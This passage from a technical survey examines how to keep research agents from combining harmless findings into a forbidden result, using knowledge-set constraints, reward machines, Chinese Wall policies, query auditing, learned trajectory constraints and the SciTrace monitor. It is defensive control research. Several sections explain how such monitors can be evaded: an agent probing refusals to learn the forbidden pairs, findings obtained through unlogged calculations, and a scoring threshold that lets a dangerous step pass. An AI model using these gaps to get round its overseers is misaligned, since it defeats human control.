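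Disguising a known discovery takes fewer resources than either method. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI on five episodes, three from the history of physics and two constructed as controls. The model had to say which of two rival accounts was the reinterpretation of the existing theory, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the original names, the model was right 87% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each account fit the data, it was right 48% of the time. When they also withheld the statistics, it was right 53% of the time.

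This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that models reason their way to discoveries. On these episodes, the model behaved as though it could remember the answer but not work it out. It was right in only 17 of 48 trials on four of the disguised episodes. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% in every condition, and the researchers think it recognized the formula despite the new names.

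But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell from 83% to 25% on the two constructed episodes, which have no history for the model to have read. Perhaps the names carried meaning it needed to reason at all. The paper does not claim that the result generalizes beyond the five episodes, and notes that renaming alone is already known to change models' accuracy on school arithmetic. Sixty trials per condition with one fairly small model cannot settle what the best current models can do. Choosing between two finished accounts is also a different task from deriving a conclusion from its premises.

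In the same paper, the researchers also tested invention by hiding a term, sin 3x, in artificial data and letting their system propose candidates. Over three runs it proposed near misses such as sin 3.7x but never the right term, although the acceptance test clearly identified sin 3x once the researchers supplied it. If that pattern held more widely, an agent could have every piece of X and still not think of X, but one hidden term is too little evidence to rely on that.

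### When reasoning has to wait for an experiment

Reasoning also runs out when a piece is missing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that make progress by testing hypotheses, some productive and others dead ends. Intelligence is a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\beta$ the agent picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share $r$ of the hypotheses is productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

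$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1 - \beta)\,r$$

If $r = 0.1$, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ picks a productive hypothesis 91% of the time and an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ does so 19% of the time, so the first progresses about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test still takes it just as long.

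The best possible agent, with $\beta = 1$, finished in 9.4 time units when a test took 1 unit, as it might in software, and in 902 when a test took 100 units, as it might in a laboratory. Both figures are about nine times the length of a test, so the gap between them comes almost entirely from the assumption that laboratory tests take a hundred times as long. The simulation shows the effect of slow tests, but it does not measure how slow real tests are or how many a given X would require.

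The model is also of little use for understanding how findings combine. As Luuk acknowledges, it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results to build new ones, which is how A and B yield X. The closest scenario starts the agents with 70% of the relevant knowledge and adds no dead ends. The agent with $\beta = 0.9$ was only 1.8 times as fast there as the one with $\beta = 0.1$, so even a mediocre agent finds the remaining knowledge quickly when it already has most of it.

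In reply to the objection about pure reasoning, Luuk says that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. However, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that four of eight new concepts in modern particle physics began without any measurement, including the charm quark and an upper limit on the mass of the Higgs. Theorists showed that existing theory required these four concepts, and experimenters used the Higgs limit to decide what to build.

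Operators therefore have to decide whether the forbidden finding is the prediction or its confirmation. If only a confirmed result is dangerous, they can let the agent reason freely and refuse the final experiment. If a well-founded prediction is already dangerous because someone else could test it, refusing the experiment is too late.

Slow experiments do give the operators more time. If each of the six experiments took 100 days instead of one, an agent working in alphabetical order would have X after 200 days instead of two.

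## Constraints that remember what the agent already knows

If a cost function can't distinguish an agent that holds A from one that holds E, the direct repair is to give it that information. The state becomes the pair $(s_t, K_t)$, where $s_t$ describes the laboratory and $K_t$ is the knowledge set. A step that takes the agent from $K$ to $K'$ then has the cost

$$c\big((s,K),\,a,\,(s',K')\big) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X \in \Omega(K', R) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

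and the limit $w$ is 0. This is still a per-step limit on a Markovian cost, but B now costs 1 after A and 0 after E. The enforcer, meaning the person or program that approves or refuses each step, only has to check whether the new finding would complete a derivation set.

### The six experiments with a memory

E and F play no part in X, so only the 16 subsets of {A, B, C, D} matter. A safe subset holds A, B or neither, and C, D or neither, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 safe subsets. The other seven contain X. Suppose the agent again proposes the experiments in alphabetical order:

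| Proposal | Pieces already held | Decision | Points so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Approve | 5 |
| B | A | Refuse, because it completes {A, B} | 5 |
| C | A | Approve | 8 |
| D | A, C | Refuse, because it completes {C, D} | 8 |
| E | A, C | Approve | 10 |
| F | A, C | Approve | 11 |

The agent ends with A, C, E and F, the best safe set. Unlike the outright ban on B and D, the rule also lets the agent reach every other harmless knowledge set.

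The rule makes every run safe, but some runs earn fewer points than they could. An agent that starts with B and D can no longer run A or C and finishes with 9 points. Taking the most valuable permitted experiment at each step works here but can fail elsewhere. If the derivation sets were {A, B} and {A, D}, an agent that began with A could no longer run B or D and would finish with 11 points. An agent that planned ahead would skip A, run the other five and earn 12.

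With $n$ pieces there are $2^n$ subsets, which is about a million for 20 pieces and over $10^{15}$ for 50. The enforcer never has to list them, because it checks each proposal by comparing one knowledge set with the list of derivation sets. The number of subsets does make planning harder for the agent, because an algorithm that learns a separate value for every state would have to visit far too many states.

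### Compressing the memory into an automaton

Much of a knowledge set is irrelevant to X, and a finite automaton can leave that part out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as events arrive. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, proposed using such machines to write reward functions, so that a learning algorithm could exploit their structure. In the notation of *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a reward machine is a tuple

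$$\mathcal{R} = \langle U, u_0, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$$

$U$ is the set of machine states and $u_0$ is the starting state. A labelling function turns each step in the environment into a set of true statements, such as "the agent has just obtained A". Given the current machine state and those statements, $\delta_u$ determines the next machine state and $\delta_r$ the reward. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) also includes terminal states, which suit X because the agent can't return from it.

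For the six experiments, four ordinary states and one terminal state are enough:

| Machine state | After A or B | After C or D | After E or F |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no pieces | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_0$ |
| $u_1$: one of A and B | X | $u_3$ | $u_1$ |
| $u_2$: one of C and D | $u_3$ | X | $u_2$ |
| $u_3$: one from each pair | X | X | $u_3$ |

The enforcer refuses any experiment that leads to X. The machine doesn't need to record which of A and B the agent ran, because each experiment runs only once, so a second finding from that pair must come from the other experiment. If the agent could repeat A, this machine would count the repeat as B. A machine that handles repeats needs ten states, one for each of the nine safe subsets and one for X.

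*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as holding just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markovian, which lets standard algorithms work. The paper also notes that an ordinary reward machine can't represent a noisy reward because it gives a fixed number for each transition. Noise affects the research value of a finding but not the ban, which depends only on whether the set of findings contains a derivation set.

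The automaton also simplifies what the agent has to learn about safety. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) assigns each step a number that is negative if the step violates the constraint and positive otherwise. It then trains a classifier to predict whether the smallest future number will be negative, instead of predicting the sum of future costs. This resembles SCPO's limit on the largest cost, except that the automaton makes violations detectable.

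How far an automaton can compress the memory depends on the pattern. If any three of 30 pieces yield X, there are about a billion subsets, but the automaton needs only four states because it just has to count to three. If X can instead come from any of 20 separate pairs, the automaton needs $2^{20} + 1$ states, or about a million. It can't use fewer, because if two safe histories have used pieces from different pairs, some next experiment completes X after one history and not after the other. The enforcer can still store this compactly, as one bit per pair, but a learner that treats every combination of bits as a separate state gains little.

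Evidence that comes in degrees causes a different problem. With the 70% and 80% coins, the odds depend only on the numbers of heads and tails, so 122 flips require at most 7,626 states. But Toro Icarte and Klassen note that reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages, the class of patterns that a finite automaton can recognize. If the agent may flip the coin without limit, no fixed number of states is enough to track the odds exactly. The operators would have to store the odds as a number or round them.

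If the operators don't know the forbidden patterns, they can't draw the machine at all and would have to infer it from labelled examples.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms had a rule of this kind long before anyone proposed one for AI. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized the rule for analysts who advise companies and see their confidential information. Under this rule, an analyst with inside knowledge of one oil company must not advise its competitor. In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's version had the force of law.

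The model sorts files into company datasets and sorts competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. Write $y$ for a file's company and $x$ for its class. A table $N$ records which user has opened which file, and it starts out empty. A user may open file $r$ if, for every file $c$ that the user has already opened,

$$x_c \neq x_r \quad \text{or} \quad y_c = y_r$$

An analyst may open a new file only if, for each file already opened, the new one belongs to the same company or to a different class. Suppose the firm advises Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new analyst may open any of the three. After opening Oil Company-A, the analyst may still open Bank-A but not Oil Company-B. If the analyst had opened Oil Company-B first, Oil Company-A would be off limits instead. Brewer and Nash prove that each user can access at most one company in each class, and they describe the policy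 as a combination of free choice and mandatory control.

The six experiments fit this model exactly. If A and B share one class, C and D share another, and E and F each have their own, the rule permits the same 36 knowledge sets as before. The fit depends on the derivation sets being pairs that share no experiments. If the sets were {A, B} and {A, D}, the wall would have to put A, B and D in one class, which would block the harmless combination of B and D and lower the best score from 12 to 11. If X needed A, B and C together, at least two of them would have to share a class, so the wall would block a harmless pair.

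Brewer and Nash compare their policy with the Bell–LaPadula model, a military scheme in which a user's clearance and a file's label determine access. In their example, three classes of three companies give 27 permissible combinations, and an administrator assigns one to each user at the start. This prevents conflicts but removes the user's choice, much as the ban on B and D does. The model also doesn't record which files a user has opened. This matters when a colleague falls ill and User-A has to take over company 8, which competes with company 2 on User-A's list, because the swap is safe only if User-A has never opened company 2's files.

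From this, Brewer and Nash conclude that Bell–LaPadula cannot express their policy. Sandhu (1992) responded in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* with a method based on a lattice, the kind of ordering of security labels that military models use. Brewer and Nash's objection applies most clearly to fixed labels, since a label that changed with every access would itself record the access history.

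Limiting what each user opens doesn't stop information from passing between users. If User-A reads Oil Company-A's files and copies something into Bank-A's, then User-B, who works with Bank-A and Oil Company-B, can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's files only if they can read no confidential information about any other company. Agents that share a laboratory notebook would need a similar rule. Brewer and Nash's rule is severe, because an analyst who has opened two companies' files can write to neither. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) relaxes it by letting the conflict relation change over time and building more walls as information spreads. The original proof also has a major flaw, which Lin pointed out in 1989, according to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*.

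Two other details carry over to research agents. Brewer and Nash attach the record to the human user, not to each program they run, since otherwise someone could open two competitors' files with two programs. A research agent's record should likewise follow it through every tool it uses. Brewer and Nash also calculate that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, and even that may not be enough. If five analysts cover five car makers but all choose Oil Company-A as well, none of them may open Oil Company-B.

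The policy makes an exception for "sanitized" information, which anyone may read because it no longer identifies the company. Brewer and Nash assume that sanitizing works and leave aside what a reader might infer from the sanitized information.

### Auditing database queries

*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) addressed the problem of inference. A census office may want to publish statistics without revealing anyone's personal details, but a user can sometimes infer those details by combining the answers to several harmless queries. Dobkin and colleagues point out that an operating system can break a complex operation into separate accesses and decide on each independently, while a database has to take into account the answers the user has already received.

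Their definition is close to that of a forbidden target. The UNKNOWN set contains the data the user must not learn, and the KNOWN set contains what the user knows, including things that aren't in the database. Each answer can enlarge KNOWN, and the database is compromised as soon as the two sets overlap.

In their example, nine contributors, C1 to C9, have given money to political parties. Users can ask only for the total given by everyone who shares an attribute, such as an industry or a region. There are twelve such totals, each covering three contributors, and none reveals an individual amount. But the sugar industry (C4, C5 and C6) gave \$120,000 and the Northeast (C1, C4 and C5) gave \$90,000. Subtracting one from the other shows that C6 gave \$30,000 more than C1. Working through five more totals in the same way gives

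$$C_2 = 4C_1 - 60{,}000, \qquad C_3 = 4C_1 - 210{,}000$$

The steel industry, which consists of C1, C2 and C3, gave \$270,000. Therefore $9C_1 - 270{,}000 = 270{,}000$, and C1 gave \$60,000. The derivation uses eight of the twelve totals. A user who already knew C1's contribution would need only two totals to find C6's.

The auditor could work out the consequences of every new answer, but Dobkin and colleagues also study a cruder rule that limits how much queries overlap. Suppose each query returns the sum of $k$ entries, any two queries share at most $r$ entries, and the user knows $l$ entries beforehand. They prove that finding another entry takes at least

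$$1 + \frac{k - (l+1)}{r}$$

queries. With $k = 10$, $r = 1$ and no prior knowledge, this is 10, so a database that answers only nine queries is safe. If the user already knows five entries, the bound falls to 5 and the database can safely answer only four. The rule is simple to enforce, but it may refuse far more than necessary, since the method they give for finding an entry in the first case takes 19 queries.

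For a research agent, the equivalent would be a cap on the number of related experiments. Such a cap would not require a list of derivation sets, but someone would still have to prove how many experiments it takes to derive X. Dobkin and colleagues could give such a proof because they knew exactly how sums combine.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline auditing, which checks past answers for a breach, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each query as it arrives. An agent doesn't unlearn a finding, so only online auditing can keep it from X. But an online auditor has to refuse some queries, and refusals can reveal information too.

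Suppose a database holds three secret numbers, and the auditor refuses a query only if the true answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and learns that it is 30. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were more than 10, the answer would have left several possibilities for each number, so the auditor would have given it. The largest can't be less than 10 either, because the sum is 30. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 10, just as they could have from the answer.

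The leak occurs because the auditor looks at the hidden answer before deciding. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, the journal version of a 2005 conference paper, prevent this with simulatable auditing. The auditor may base its decision on the earlier queries, the earlier answers and the new query, but not on the new query's true answer. The user has all of this information and could predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data. In the example, the auditor notices that the largest number might be 10 and refuses the query whatever the real numbers are. The drawback is that it also refuses when the database holds 2, 3 and 25, though the answer would have been safe.

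The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* apply the same solution to probabilities. Their policy rejects a query if its answer would make the user assign more than a 15% probability to the true secret. Suppose the secret is an age from 20 to 39, each equally likely, and the user asks whether it is below 25. A "yes" leaves five ages at 20% each, while a "no" leaves 15 at less than 7% each. If an auditor rejected the query only when the answer was "yes", the rejection would reveal the answer. The slides therefore require the limit to hold for every possible secret, so the auditor must always reject this query.

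*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead has the auditor work out what each refusal reveals and include it in later decisions. This may allow more answers, but the auditor has to reason correctly about its own refusals.

### Refusals to a research agent

A laboratory might run an experiment first and then decide whether to release the result. In a variant of the example, the agent already knows A, and B has two possible outcomes, one of which occurs in one run out of ten and yields X when combined with A. If the laboratory withholds only that outcome, the agent can infer it from the missing result and still obtain X, so withholding it prevents nothing.

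A simulatable rule applies before the experiment starts. It blocks B after A because some possible outcome of B would complete X, so the refusal doesn't depend on what B would have shown. But the agent loses B's 4 points even in the nine runs out of ten where the result would have been harmless, an average loss of 3.6 points.

Deciding in advance protects the results of experiments, but not the list of derivation sets. Suppose the agent in the original example doesn't know which findings combine. It runs A, then proposes each of the other experiments in turn, withdrawing each proposal after hearing the decision. The enforcer refuses only B, so the agent learns that A and B belong together. Once it has run C, the refusal of D reveals the other pair. The agent still has neither missing result, but it knows which ones to look for, both in the monitored laboratory and outside it. This knowledge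 is most useful to an agent rewarded for X.

Publishing the list would make every refusal predictable, but it would also give the agent everything it could have learned from the refusals. The operators could instead add false pairs to the list. If the enforcer also treats E and F as a forbidden pair, the agent finds three pairs and can't tell from the refusals alone which one is false. Its best safe set is then A, C and E, worth 10 points instead of 11. The outright ban on B and D reveals that they are sensitive, but not what they combine with. With either method, the operators give up some harmless research to hide part of the list.

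### What the enforcer has to know

All of these rules assume that the enforcer can list the derivation sets. If the list contains {A, B} but not {C, D}, the agent's best permitted plan is A, C, D, E and F, worth 13 points. That plan includes X. Even an agent that cares nothing about X chooses this plan, because the gap in the list lets it earn two more points.

The enforcer must also see everything the agent has learned. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* says that adding a "perfect" machine state to the agent's observation makes the problem Markovian. That condition is hard to meet. If the labelling function misses even one finding, such as A, perhaps because the agent obtained it by an unlogged calculation, the machine stays in $u_0$ and the enforcer approves B.

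Brewer and Nash avoid this difficulty by counting a user as possessing only information that is on the computer and that the user has opened there. Their system therefore treats an analyst who learned about Oil Company-A in a previous job as having no information about it. Dobkin and colleagues include outside knowledge in the KNOWN set, but the auditor still has to find out what that knowledge is, as the operators would have to find out what a language model learned in training.

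Writing the list also requires knowing a good deal about how to reach X. A complete list of derivation sets gives directions to X, so the operators have to guard it about as carefully as X itself.

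## Learning a trajectory constraint from labelled histories

An expert who can't list every dangerous combination may still recognize one in the complete record of a project. Operators can have experts label whole histories as safe or unsafe, then train a model to predict the labels. The trained model replaces the function $f$ that nobody could write down. Low and Kumar argue that it is easier for a person or program to spot an unsafe pattern in a history than to demonstrate safe expert behavior, which many other methods of learning constraints require.

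### From one label to a score for every step

Low and Kumar's safety model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a history one step at a time and carries a summary forward. The summary $h_t$ is a list of numbers that starts at zero. At each step the network receives the state, the action and the summary, and it produces two outputs: an updated summary and the probability $p_t$ that the step is safe. The probability that the whole history is safe is the product

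$$P(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Training pushes this product toward 1 for histories labelled safe and toward 0 for the others. Nobody labels individual steps, but one low factor is enough to bring the product close to zero, so the network can learn to attribute an unsafe label to a single step.

Suppose the network has learned the rule for the six experiments. A appears in many safe histories, so its factor is close to 1, and the summary then records that the agent has run it. If B comes next, its factor is close to 0. After E, the summary is different and B's factor stays close to 1. The summary serves the same purpose as the state of an automaton, but the network learned it from examples and it is hard to read.

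### Giving the summary to the policy

The policy receives the summary along with the state, so it can avoid B after A without avoiding B altogether. Low and Kumar want the average of $P(\text{safe})$ over runs to be at least $d$. They enforce a stricter condition that is easier to optimize because it is a sum over steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right] \ge \log d$$

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 1 to 99 runs being safe and 0.00001 to the hundredth. The average probability is 0.99, above a target of 0.9. But the average log probability is −0.115, below log 0.9 (−0.105), so the policy fails.

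The algorithm maximizes the reward plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the logarithms. The weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily unsafe behavior is penalized. It rises while the policy fails to meet the condition and falls when the policy meets it with a margin. When Low and Kumar adjusted $\lambda$ using the original average instead, the policy missed the safety target in every robot task they report.

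The experiments covered nine simulated control tasks. In some, a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit. In others, it could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, a script labelled about 400,000 trajectories, and the trained network classified 97–99% of them correctly. The target was for 90% of runs to comply with the true rule, which neither the network nor the policy had access to. The full method learned to comply but earned less reward than an agent trained without the constraint, which broke the rule.

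A policy that received the state without the summary could not fully comply with the constraint. It did worse than the full method on two walking robots and a car, but it still did decently on almost all the tasks. Low and Kumar attribute the decent results to the fact that the history can sometimes be inferred from the current state. For example, a robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago. This inference may not be possible in a laboratory, where the bench can look the same after A as after E.

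The summary also affects how many points a safe agent can earn. Suppose A fails half the time, and the laboratory looks the same whether or not A worked. An agent with the summary can try A first and run B only if A failed, earning 4.5 points on average. Without the summary, a safe agent has to choose one of the two in advance, and its best choice is B, worth 4 points.

Two features of the method are poorly suited to a research agent. The first is the target $d$. A 90% target lets one run in ten acquire X, but setting $d$ to 1 makes the condition practically impossible to meet. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and a network's probabilities almost always stay slightly below 1, so $\lambda$ would keep rising until the reward hardly counted. The second is the training data. Low and Kumar saved the trajectories of an unconstrained agent as it learned, which is harmless in a simulator. With a real research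 agent, every unsafe history would be one in which the agent had already acquired X, so the operators would need a great many invented or simulated histories instead.

### The earlier planning method

The approach grew out of work on side effects that designers fail to anticipate. In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) sort whole trajectories into categories such as no side effect, mild and severe, and limit the share of runs in each. They reject methods based on temporal logic, a formal language for patterns over time, because someone must specify the rule beforehand.

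Their classifier labels the complete trajectory but doesn't score each step, so the training method has to determine which actions to change. One version makes every action in a bad run less likely. If an agent ran A, B, E and F, and the combination of A and B caused the bad label, this update would discourage E and F too. The other version calculates how a small change to each action would change the classifier's output. This requires the transition model, which gives the probability of every outcome of every action.

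Low, Kumar and Sanner compared the versions with and without the transition model on two tasks, each with about 200,000 labelled trajectories. In the first, a vehicle could spend no more than one step in a dirty zone. In the second, a heating system could not let a server room stay above 21°C for more than one step in a row. The goal was for 95% of runs to have no side effects. The version with the transition model almost always met the goal in the first task and did so in most training runs of the second. The version without it never met the goal in the first task and failed to converge in the second.

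A research agent rarely has a reliable transition model, because it runs experiments to find out what happens. The 2024 method is more useful here because its per-step scores let the policy learn without such a model.

### Learning from fewer labels

A direct successor drops one more requirement. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, assume that a violation is irreversible, which is a natural assumption for knowledge. Their network estimates the probability $q_t$ that no violation has happened by step $t$, and scores each step by the ratio

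$$\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}$$

If $q$ is 0.98 after A and 0.02 after B, then B's ratio is about 0.02. If the agent then runs E, which is harmless, $q$ stays at 0.02 and E's ratio is 1, so E isn't penalized for what came before it.

A reviewer can also label part of a history. If the record is safe up to step 20 but unsafe by step 40, the violation happened somewhere in steps 21 to 40. To reduce labelling, the method uses the network's uncertainty to choose which new runs to send for review. Across 12 simulated control tasks, it learned to satisfy the constraint without being given the cost or the limit. It used labels much more efficiently than another method with equally little information, and was competitive with methods that had more.

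However, the labels in these benchmarks came from comparing a hidden total cost with a threshold, which is a budget. A budget with a fixed cost for each experiment cannot express the rule for A to D. The network's summary could in principle represent combinations, but success at learning budgets is only weak evidence that the network would learn them.

Other recent methods learn the constraint from different evidence but return to per-step costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers a cost function and its limit from preferences, but the cost depends only on the current state and action. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a constraint on whole trajectories as the product of a permission score $\phi(s,a)$ for each step. Like a per-step cost, this product misses forbidden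 combinations of permitted steps unless the state records what the agent has found.

### SciTrace: asking a language model to judge the history

The methods described so far were tested on robots, vehicles and buildings. Work on research agents has relied on a language model's judgment instead of a classifier trained on labelled histories.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system that takes a request through discussion, simulated experiments and writing to a draft paper. SafeScientist has separate monitors for the request, the discussion between agents and the use of tools, plus an ethics reviewer for the draft. *SciTrace* points out that a warning at one stage doesn't reach the next, and that the tool monitor can approve every call in a dangerous sequence. It adds two forms of memory to address these problems.

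The first is a cumulative risk state. At each of four stages (Thinker, Experimenter, Writer and Reviewer), the language model assigns one of five levels: safe, low-risk, warning, high-risk or block. The overall level is the highest so far, raised by one step when certain pairs of risk categories occur together. Without the pair rule, two low-risk findings would stay low-risk, which is the same flaw as in SCPO's running maximum. The rule partly fixes this by raising two low-risk findings to a warning if their categories form a listed pair, but it works on nine broad categories and not on the findings themselves.

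The second is a check of each tool call against every earlier call. The language model answers three questions, and the answers give a score:

$$s = 0.4 \cdot H + 0.4 \cdot C + r$$

$H$ is 1 if the research request itself is harmful, and $C$ is 1 if the call and the ones before it form a dangerous combination. The term $r$ is 0, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on whether the call on its own looks safe, uncertain or unsafe. SciTrace allows a call that scores below 0.4, modifies one that scores from 0.4 to 0.5, and blocks anything higher.

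Suppose the agent has run A and proposes B. Because the request is harmless and B is safe on its own, the score is exactly 0.4 even if the model recognizes the combination. SciTrace then suggests an alternative instead of blocking the call. Switching to E would prevent X, but a slightly altered B might still complete it.

Swaminathan and colleagues also tried a stricter setting that blocks anything above 0.3, which would include this case. On one model, it raised the share of safe tool calls from 92.5% to 94.1% and lowered the quality score from 3.72 to 3.63 out of 5. The drop in quality is small on this benchmark, but the benchmark contains no ordinary harmless research.

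### The measured gains

Swaminathan and colleagues used SciSafetyBench, a test set that Zhu and colleagues built with SafeScientist. It has 240 research tasks and 120 tool tasks, spread evenly over physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine. The tool tasks involve 30 simulated instruments. The share of safe tool calls rose with all four language models tested:

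| Model | No safeguards | SafeScientist | SciTrace | Gain over SafeScientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.5% | 76.3% | 91.2% | 14.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.2% | 78.1% | 92.5% | 14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 79.5% | 93.8% | 14.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 81.2% | 94.7% | 13.5 points |

The average gain is 14.3 points. All four models date from 2024, so these figures may not carry over to current models. Zhu and colleagues measured 50.0% for SafeScientist's tool monitor with ordinary users and 47.5% with malicious ones, far below the 76–81% in the table. The two papers probably counted safe calls differently, so the comparison within the table is more informative than the absolute percentages.

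Most of the improvement comes from the tool check. On Qwen2.5-72B, adding only the stage-by-stage reasoning with its risk state raised the safe share from 78.1% to 79.2%, while adding only the tool check raised it to 89.7%. Recognizing combinations explains part of the gain. When Swaminathan and colleagues gave $C$ no weight and increased the other weights, the complete system's safe share fell from 92.5% to 86.0%, still well above SafeScientist's. The extra checks made each run 37–44% slower.

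The evidence for the risk state is weaker than it looks. In tests where one agent tried to steer a discussion toward unsafe work, the average rejection rate rose from 39.1% to 65.2%. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the increase to memory of earlier turns. But the increase was between 25.8 and 26.4 points for all five kinds of attack, including those they describe as single-turn, where memory should help much less.

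### What the 78.8% figure counts

SciTrace caught 78.8% (63 of 80) of the dangerous sequences that SafeScientist missed. This headline result on combinations comes from Qwen2.5-72B alone. The 80 sequences were those where SafeScientist's monitor had approved every call and GPT-4o then judged the complete sequence unsafe. They averaged 3.5 calls, and the longest had seven. With 80 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 69% and 86%.

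GPT-4o therefore supplied the labels. The 80 exclude any dangerous combination that GPT-4o failed to recognize, so the figure measures how often SciTrace agrees with GPT-4o, not how many dangerous combinations it catches. In an informal check on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores correlated at about 0.81 with human labels in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.) Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation needs expert annotators and a second judge.

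The definition of a catch is also generous. A sequence counts as caught if SciTrace blocks or modifies at least one call in it, for any reason, even if the agent could still reach the dangerous result another way.

The largest gap is that the test doesn't measure false alarms, because SciSafetyBench contains no harmless projects. A checker that flagged every call would catch 80 out of 80. Zhu and colleagues used language models to propose high-risk research tasks, then had human experts confirm that each was risky. If one project in a thousand were dangerous and the checker flagged 5% of harmless ones, a rate invented for illustration, then among 10,000 projects it would flag about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 500 harmless ones. The published results don't show whether the real rate is 5%, 0.5% or 50%.

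The scoring also rewards refusal. In their comparison of research systems, Zhu and colleagues gave every refused task a perfect safety score of 5 and left it out of the quality average. SafeScientist refused 90% of 20 biology tasks, so its quality average covers only two. SciTrace uses the same metrics and refused 92–95% of requests. If it also leaves out refusals, its claim to preserve quality rests on the 5–8% of requests it did not refuse.

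Swaminathan and colleagues offer evidence that SciTrace doesn't simply refuse risky tasks. Its agents proposed nearly the same mix of tools as SafeScientist's, and outright refusals rose by only 5.9 points, compared with 12.2 for safe redirections and 19.2 for safe completions. This suggests that SciTrace often finds a safer way to do a risky task, but it doesn't show how SciTrace treats tasks that were safe from the start.

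Zhu and colleagues also did not design the benchmark around combinations. Swaminathan and colleagues describe one of its four risk types as "multi-step tool trajectories", but the *SciTrace* project page calls it "intrinsic execution hazards". The second name fits Zhu and colleagues' definition, which covers tasks that look neutral but are dangerous to carry out, so a single dangerous procedure would qualify.

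### Combinations missing from the labels

A learned constraint can fail on combinations that its labels don't cover, even if every label is correct. Suppose the training histories come from an agent that runs the six experiments in alphabetical order and stops at various points. Every unsafe history contains both A and B, including those that also contain C and D. A network that learns only "A and B are unsafe together" predicts every label correctly. Testing it on more histories from the same agent would not reveal the mistake.

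Because of this mistake, the agent's best permitted plan includes X once the constraint takes effect, just as it does when a list of derivation sets omits {C, D}. Optimization makes the mistake matter more because it moves the agent away from the histories that produced the labels.

Low and Kumar's robots also changed their behavior under the constraint, yet they complied with the true rule. Their task was easier because an example of a robot moving slightly too fast helps to classify one moving a little faster. Combinations of findings don't vary smoothly, so a network that learns that A and B yield X has learned nothing about C and D.

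Low, Gong and Kumar's method could correct the mistake, because it labels new runs from the latest policy and retrains. But outside a simulator, the first run to take the second route would already have acquired X. Experts could label invented histories instead, but this works only if someone thinks to include a history with both C and D, and the expert realizes what the two imply together. An expert who doesn't will label the history safe, and the network will learn to permit it.

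A language model is trained on far more text than any set of labelled histories contains, so it may detect dangerous combinations that no operator thought of. But SciTrace caught only 9 of 14 cases in information science, compared with 54 of 66 in other fields. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that SciTrace's concept of a dangerous combination fits laboratory work better than it fits collecting personal data.

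If X is new to science, no text describes the combination, so the model has to infer that C and D yield X. SciTrace uses the same language model for the agent and the checker. If that model can make the inference, the agent may be able to make it too, and if it can't, the check won't stop the agent from collecting both C and D.

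## Charging the agent for information gained about the forbidden target

Every rule so far has depended on a person or model recognizing that a particular set of findings yields X. An information charge instead uses probabilities to measure how much information each finding provides about X. Weak evidence adds a little to the agent's running total and decisive evidence adds a lot, and the total must stay within a budget.

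### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

Suppose X is the correct answer among several candidates, and the agent gives each candidate $x$ a probability $p(x)$. The agent's uncertainty, measured in bits, is the entropy

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin, 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely candidates and 0 for an answer the agent already knows. Write $H(X \mid Y)$ for the average uncertainty that remains once the agent has the finding $Y$. The difference is the mutual information between X and the finding:

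$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

*Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Bu and Fu, 2024) uses the same difference to measure how much an observation leaks about a secret.

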